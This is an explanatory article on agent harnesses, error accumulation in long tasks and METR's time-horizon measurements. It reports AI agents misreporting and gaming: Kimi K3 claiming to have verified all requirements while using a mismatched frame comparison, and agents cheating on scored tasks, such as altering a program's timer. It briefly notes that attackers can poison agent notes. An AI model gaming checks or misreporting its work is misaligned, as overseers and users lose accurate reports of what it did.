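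When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the older part of the run and the summary replaces it. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a harness of the same name for everyday tasks. It compacts when the text reaches 90% of its budget, keeping the user's original request and the most recent steps word for word. If the text still gets close to the hard limit, the harness deletes the history it ranks as least valuable.

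In one run that Li and colleagues examined, compaction reduced 1,450 messages to three, or about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The summary still contained the location of the work, the scores so far, the options the agent had rejected and the point at which to resume. The run later failed, apparently for reasons other than compaction.

Whoever writes the summary, whether a person or a model, has to guess what later steps will need and may leave out something important. For example, a user might start with the instruction "leave anything my daughter uses". If no such subscription turns up in the first hundred steps, the instruction looks unimportant and may be left out of the summary just before it matters. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that compaction can remove safety instructions in this way.

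An agent can preserve information by writing notes to files, which survive when the harness shortens the context. The usual comparison is with a computer that has limited working memory and a large disk. But notes can become outdated. If the agent writes "backup service: unused" on Monday and the user restores a lost file from that service on Wednesday, the note will be wrong but look as authoritative as before. Experiments have shown that outdated and irrelevant memories can do considerable harm. An attacker who gets text into the agent's notes can also influence runs long afterwards.

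### Dividing and checking the work

A *sub-agent* runs its own loop on part of the task, with its own context window, and returns a short answer to the main agent. For example, Claude Code can start one to search a large collection of code, so that the main agent doesn't have to read the irrelevant files. METR's harness Triframe uses several sub-agents before every action. One suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others compare the proposals. The harness then carries out only the one they judge best.

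Information can be lost both when the main agent assigns a task and when the sub-agent reports back. Suppose the main agent is deciding whether to cancel a backup service and asks a sub-agent when the user last opened it, without explaining why. The sub-agent might correctly report "not since March", but it has no reason to add that the service makes copies every night without being opened. The main agent sees only the answer it asked for and cancels the service.

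*Checkpoints* are saved states from which a run can continue after a failure. OneDayAgent saves the answer and the files from each completed part of the task. In an experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate harness kept the last ten states and could return to an earlier one. Returning to an earlier state works well for editing files, because the harness can restore them together with the record. It's riskier when the agent has acted on the outside world. If the harness goes back to a state from before a purchase, the record no longer shows the purchase, though the user has still been charged, and the agent may well buy the item again.

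Self-checking is meant to catch cases where an agent declares an unfinished job complete. OneDayAgent compares the finished product with the original request and repairs what is missing. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 104 everyday tasks, using the same model in every configuration and a different model to score the results. The average score was 0.771 when the harness neither divided the task into parts nor checked the result. Either measure alone raised it to 0.804, and both together raised it to 0.821. The average run grew from 28 to 54 minutes.

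The check can also produce false confidence. Li and colleagues read all 45 failed runs of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a set of hard programming and command-line tasks. In 35 of them, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified all the requirements.

One of these tasks was to design a chip for a game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. The agent didn't have the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare with. It made some genuine repairs, but a small mismatch remained. It then got the two to match by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output. When the harness prompted it to check its work again, it spent seven more turns making the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Rechecking didn't help because the agent had no new evidence.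 Chen and colleagues report the same pattern more widely, with models correcting themselves much better when a test or another outside signal shows them the error.

### Does the ability lie in the model or the harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, among models of similar strength, the harness often affects an agent's success on long tasks more than the model does. A model's only record of earlier steps is what the harness gives it, so the harness controls how soon the model receives information about an error and how long important facts stay in its context. The researchers argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the harness determines how the agent responds to them.

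In one experiment, researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. The simplest harness could not recover from errors, while the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times that between models.

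That ratio depends heavily on what they chose to compare. They picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Li and colleagues paired a much more varied set of models with four existing harnesses. These are the percentages of 63 tasks that each pairing solved on Terminal-Bench 4, the set of command-line tasks that includes the game console:

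| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The same calculation on these scores gives the opposite result, with the variance between models about 8.4 times the variance between harnesses. With only the two strongest models, Claude and GPT, the ratio is about 1.5. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of the variation is due to chance.

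Wang and colleagues tested five openly available models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced any answer than in how accurate its answers were.

In the table, Claude beats GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but loses to it by 30 in PI, so which model does better on these tasks depends on the harness. PI is a plain harness with four tools and no default time limit on commands. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands there, which prevented many of them from hanging. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower. GPT didn't get its best score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, on any of the study's three sets of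 tasks.

Li and colleagues traced one such difference in two runs. Kimi had to move some text in an image, and in both harnesses it gave the image editor a command that made it hang. PI waited until the task's 40-minute limit ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and Kimi then worked out what was wrong, checked the image and finished. This counts both for and against the argument of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Kimi diagnosed the problem itself, and models initiated 180 of the 192 responses to failures that Li and colleagues classified, but a model can't respond to a failure that the harness never reports.

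Other comparisons found that the harness made little difference. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits much of the recent progress in practical work to Claude Code and Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing models inside them. METR had been running such tests since April 2025. In its 2026 comparison, it repeatedly resampled the results to check how reliable they were. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR didn't consider either difference statistically significant. However, METR's agents work alone, while people using Claude Code and Codex often check and correct them along the way, so the post could still be right about supervised work.

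*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harnesses on AI research tasks and found that the three models tested ranked in the same order with each. Changing the harness changed a model's best score from three runs by at most 0.035 and its average score by up to 0.055. These differences are small, but they suggest that a harness may affect how consistently an agent performs well more than the best it can do.

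*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports much larger effects. Starace tested five models on general research questions in three harnesses. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the harnesses organised the work.

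Older results show that both the model and the harness can have large effects on scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores in one programming harness rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. With GPT-4o as the fixed model, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in a specialised harness and 34% in a general one. Using data from the same leaderboard, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues argue that asking which harness someone is running sometimes makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

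The evidence is reasonably consistent with the idea that a poor harness can waste much of a model's ability, while competent harnesses often give similar results. Replacing one competent harness with another may then change little, as METR found, unless the new one conflicts with how a particular model tends to work. The evidence doesn't establish a fixed percentage of performance that comes from the model, and training makes the model's contribution even harder to separate because a model can learn habits that suit one harness. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved the same model by 0.6 points in one harness and 22.6 in another.

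## What theory predicts about errors in long tasks

An agent takes many steps to complete a long task, whichever harness runs it, and gets some of them wrong. Probability theory gives a simple prediction of how quickly these mistakes add up. Test results match the prediction only roughly, and researchers disagree about why.

### When one error is enough

Suppose a task takes n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, and nobody repairs anything. The task then succeeds only if all n steps go right:

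P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task, assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them causes failure. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% raises that chance to 90%.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument well known in talks he gave in 2023. He applied it to the tokens that a language model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that systems which generate text one token at a time would never be reliable without a fundamental redesign. His conclusion needs several premises:

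- The chance of an error stays the same throughout the answer, and better training doesn't make it negligible.
- Errors occur independently of one another.
- A single error spoils the whole answer.
- The system cannot get back to a correct answer afterwards.

If e were 1%, a reply of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Chatbots routinely write good replies of that length, so either e is far smaller or most errors don't matter much. For example, a line of verse can continue in many acceptable ways. The argument is more worrying for agents, because an agent asked to close an account may have only one correct choice and no way to undo a mistake.

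The success rate also depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong overall, but all the mistakes occur in one run out of ten, in which it misunderstands the website and gets 10% of its steps wrong. The other nine runs succeed, so the success rate over 100 steps is about 90%. With independent errors at the same average rate, it would be about 37%.

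To find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues start from this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Progress that seems to be levelling off on tests of single steps may still produce agents that can handle much longer tasks. LeCun's formula therefore supports optimism as readily as pessimism, as long as p keeps rising. But the improvement is harder than "less than one percentage point" suggests,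 because the agent has to stop making nine in ten of its mistakes, and the ones that remain may well be the hardest to remove.

### Catching mistakes

The premise that agents cannot recover is plainly too strong. In the invented run described earlier, the agent paused the film subscription by mistake and then cancelled it. If an agent catches and corrects a share r of its errors before they do harm, the loss per step falls from e to e(1 − r):

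P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 0.01) and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 0.9), unrepaired errors remain on 0.1% of steps. The repairs have the same effect as raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, so the agent can handle tasks of the same length as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

The value of r depends on the step, since an agent can redo a bad search but may be unable to restore a closed account. Suppose r is 0 for one step in ten and 0.9 for the rest. The average loss per step is then 0.0019, and the length at 50% success drops from 693 steps to about 365. More than half of the failures come from the irreversible tenth of the steps. This is a good reason to have a person approve those steps, since approving every search would take much more of their time and prevent fewer failures.

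Checking can also do harm. If the agent wrongly changes 1% of the steps it had got right, it introduces about as many errors as it originally made and does slightly worse than if it had never checked. Repeated checks help only if they can catch different errors. Kimi K3's checks in the game console task could not, so r stayed at 0 for that error.

### A half-life for agents

pⁿ is hard to test on realistic tasks because nobody knows how many steps they contain, or how large a step is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need to do it. Ord borrowed the *hazard rate* from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has failed so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is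 roughly constant for each minute of human time.

A constant hazard gives the same kind of curve as radioactive decay. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, for example, has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, so there is no need to decide what counts as a step.

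The horizon at any other success rate s follows from the formula above, with minutes in place of steps:

Tₛ = T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon only about 0.015 times. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore achieve 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

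Ord drew these curves over METR's published results for six agents on tasks with known or estimated human times. His curves, which have one adjustable number, fitted about as well as METR's, which have two. He made no formal statistical comparison and called the evidence suggestive. He also took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The repair formula weakens that inference. If an agent repairs a constant share of its errors, its hazard is lower but still constant, so a careful agent that repairs nothing and a careless one that repairs a lot produce curves of the same shape.

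People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. About half of the human attempts succeeded at an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but the rate was above 20%. People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes. Ord pointed out that the human figures also combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks even if each person had a constant hazard.

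### The gap between 50% and 80%

The half-life model's easiest prediction to check is that an agent's 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper he was analysing, reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

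The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On its older set of 170 tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For a task that takes a person 27 minutes, the half-life model predicts that the agent fails about 6% of the time, less than a third of the 20% failure rate on METR's curve.

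Some of this could be noise. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR (2026) says it has no idea whether the true value is nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. However, to match an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the half-life would have to be 84 minutes, which is below that interval. The 80% figure is uncertain too. METR read both horizons off one fitted curve, so an error in the curve's slope would distort the ratio between them. The earlier agents missed the prediction in the same direction, which makes it less likely that chance explains everything.

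In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a new analysis that fitted a *Weibull* curve to METR's results:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the scale, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. All the estimates of k for AI agents were below 1, with most around 0.6, and the human estimate was about 0.37. Newer agents had longer horizons because λ had improved, while k had hardly changed.

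A lower k is not simply better or worse. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
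| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |

Even a k of 0.6 doesn't bring the 80% horizon down to 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, which would have explained its wide gap, but its estimated k was similar to those of other agents. This puzzled him, and he suspected there was too little data on any single model.

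The 99% horizon is far less certain than the 80% one. METR's log-logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit the results about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. Kwa and colleagues had already said that they could not measure horizons confidently even at 95%. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 cannot get a usable number from any of these formulas and will have to test the agent many times on the actual work.

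### Does the risk fall during a run?

The hazard can fall during a task because an agent that misunderstands the request or picks the wrong approach will often fail early, and one that gets past that point may have little left to go wrong. The hazard measured across many tasks can also fall when no individual run becomes safer. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and as runs on the harder tasks fail, a growing share of the remaining runs are on easier ones. Ord mentioned this second possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

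Imagine that half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is 1,000 minutes on the easy ones and 50 minutes on the hard ones. Each kind follows the constant-hazard rule exactly:

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 200 minutes | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 400 minutes | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

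The average success rate falls from 59% at 100 minutes to 47% at 200 minutes, rather than to the 35% expected under the squaring rule. The decline is smaller because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at 100 minutes, and its success rate on the easy ones drops much more slowly. The mixture has a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

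Real work mixes easier and harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The half-life model squares the success rate when task length doubles, so it predicts only 21% for the longer tasks. Success again fell more slowly than that. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, against a prediction of 5%. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own agents' work. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, and this variation could make the average fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

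Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a separate difficulty for each of METR's tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss found an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the success rate. Moss therefore argued that METR's headline figures at 80% success were about ten times too high.

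People who work with METR disputed this in the replies. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length together, so its figure already reflects some of the variation, and Moss accepted that the post had mischaracterised the method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models probably disagree partly because many of the human times are estimates. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Moss's model treats those errors as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician handled the estimated times separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore vary more than tenfold depending on how the same test results are analysed.

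Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that better horizon curves would not show whether the hazard falls during a task. Whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve, and so do mixtures in which the hazard rises during every task. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, so its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises.

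Running the same task twice gives information that the curve lacks. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 100-minute task are as risky as one run of an equally difficult 200-minute task. In the imaginary mixture above, both 100-minute runs succeed 47% of the time, the same as one 200-minute run. If the hazard rises during a run, two short runs are safer than one run twice as long, because they avoid the especially dangerous later part. If the hazard falls, the two short runs are riskier.

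Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In the older data, all five leading models' results pointed to a rising hazard, the opposite of what Ord had concluded. For the median model, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as a single run of a task 1.3 times as long. No model in the older or newer data showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the evidence against inferring a falling one. In the newer data, Zhao could compare runs started at different times for only five leading models, and three of them showed a rise. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a 30-minute task is like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. The second assumption can't be checked with METR's data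 because its tasks are all different.

A human minute may not always represent the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI agents between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get harder quickly. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An apparently rising hazard could simply mean that longer tasks contain harder work.

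These explanations call for different precautions. If the risk of error falls during a run, a user should check the agent's understanding early and can then leave it alone. If the risk rises, the user should split the job or check the later stages more closely. If the risk instead differs between tasks, a record of which ones the agent usually gets wrong is most useful, since the time elapsed would not help predict errors.

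*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this more directly by making the same kind of task longer and counting the failures across 10,664 runs. It compared three possible shapes for the decline in success: the pⁿ curve, a straight line, and a plateau that collapses at some critical length. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed the plateau and collapse, which is much harder to anticipate from short trials. None of the three shapes allowed for a hazard that falls gradually, so the study could not have found one. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so an error rate measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to how long the same agent will last on another.

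## The length of tasks that agents can complete

The time horizons in the half-life argument all came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that began publishing them in March 2025. Its longest estimate was then about an hour. By November 2026, journalists covering its work were writing about a full working week. The reliability of such a figure depends on how METR calculates it.

### Tasks, people and runs

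METR starts by collecting tasks that a program can score. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions.

To count as long, a task also has to be hard to split up. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

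Next, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead.

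The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, though a programmer who already knows the code might need much less time.

METR then tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, within a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores every run. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process takes at least a week or two, which is partly why METR has not published a horizon for many well-known models.

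### Reading a horizon off the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a success or failure for each run. For each agent it fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A more capable agent has a higher α. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task doubles in length.

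To find the 50% horizon, set the left side to zero. Then log₂(t) = α/β, so

T₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose the fit for some agent gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Then α/β is 7, and the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| Human time | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | +2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | +1.2 | 77% |
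| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

For the 80% horizon the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. That gives log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69, which is 26 minutes.

This calculation doesn't use the model's release date, so the steady exponential growth that METR finds when it plots horizons against release dates comes from the results. Nguyen and Fithian criticise several other aspects of the method but don't dispute this.

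The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, β. METR's older figures imply a β of about 0.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller β explains why Opus 4.5 could set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out. It looked as if the model had improved only at long tasks.

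However, a METR researcher found that curves predicted results held back from the fit better when all models shared one slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons, so much of Opus 4.5's unusual gap was probably noise.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

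The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because agents often write code in one go and look fewer things up. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work unattended. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, introduces METR as a group that tests how long AI systems can handle difficult tasks on their own.

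METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent would be scored as succeeding only 98% of the time and wouldn't reach 99% at any task length.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

These are METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models:

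| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
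| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The first five rows come from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction, made on 3 March, lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It would lower the estimate for Opus 4.5 by at most an hour, from 5.3 hours to 4.3, which is small compared with the width of its interval.

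Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January and switched testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new set probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty.

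Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the growth between them looked faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The choice of starting year matters even more:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

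Starting from a five-hour horizon, the slowest of these rates leads to 18 hours a year later and the fastest to 87. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. Her forecast allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take that figure literally, but she concluded that her forecasts for software were already much too conservative.

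To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, but Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

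Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Adding long tasks in January lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the model's estimated task length. For Opus 4.6, the next model, the upper end was back up to 5.5 times the estimate.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the tasks as much as the model's ability. The 80% horizon was still within the measurable range, and Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

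### If the human times are wrong

Errors in the measured human completion times carry over into every time horizon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. With about four attempts at a task, one unusually fast programmer can considerably change the estimate of how long it takes humans.

METR's analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, accounts for the uncertainty in those times. This made the intervals around the time horizons 14% wider.

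Failed attempts turned out to matter more. METR averages only the successful times, but someone who gives up after five hours would presumably have needed more than five hours to finish. Counting failed attempts lengthens the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Correcting for the hired workers' lack of context would have the opposite effect, since METR thinks that lack of context makes its human times too long.

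The timed workers could also be faster or slower than skilled people in general. If that difference were as large as the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could then be 2.3 hours or 12 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

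That reasoning fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more capable people to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the four-minute ones. The slower group would then need 32 hours for the longest tasks, so the growth from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview would be 8.9 doublings instead of 7.9, and the doubling time would be 11% shorter. An error of that size would matter little in judging whether agents are improving quickly, but it could matter to a company deciding whether to give an agent a particular job.

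### When the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might instead change the clock that times the program. METR looks for such runs and must then decide what to do with them.

METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on how it counted runs in which the model cheated than on anything else. The 50% horizon was 11 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it treated them as missing data, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

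An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks. It completes four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats in four. Using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, and looking only at these ten runs, the horizons would be:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 hours |
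| As missing | 4 of 6 (67%) | 36 hours |
| As success | 8 of 10 (80%) | 79 hours |

The success rate doubles while the horizon becomes eight times as long, because the curve falls so gently with task length that a modest change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. The two higher figures are also well beyond the lengths of the tasks that the agent attempted, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape at those lengths. The same is true of the 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, since METR distrusts estimates above 16 hours.

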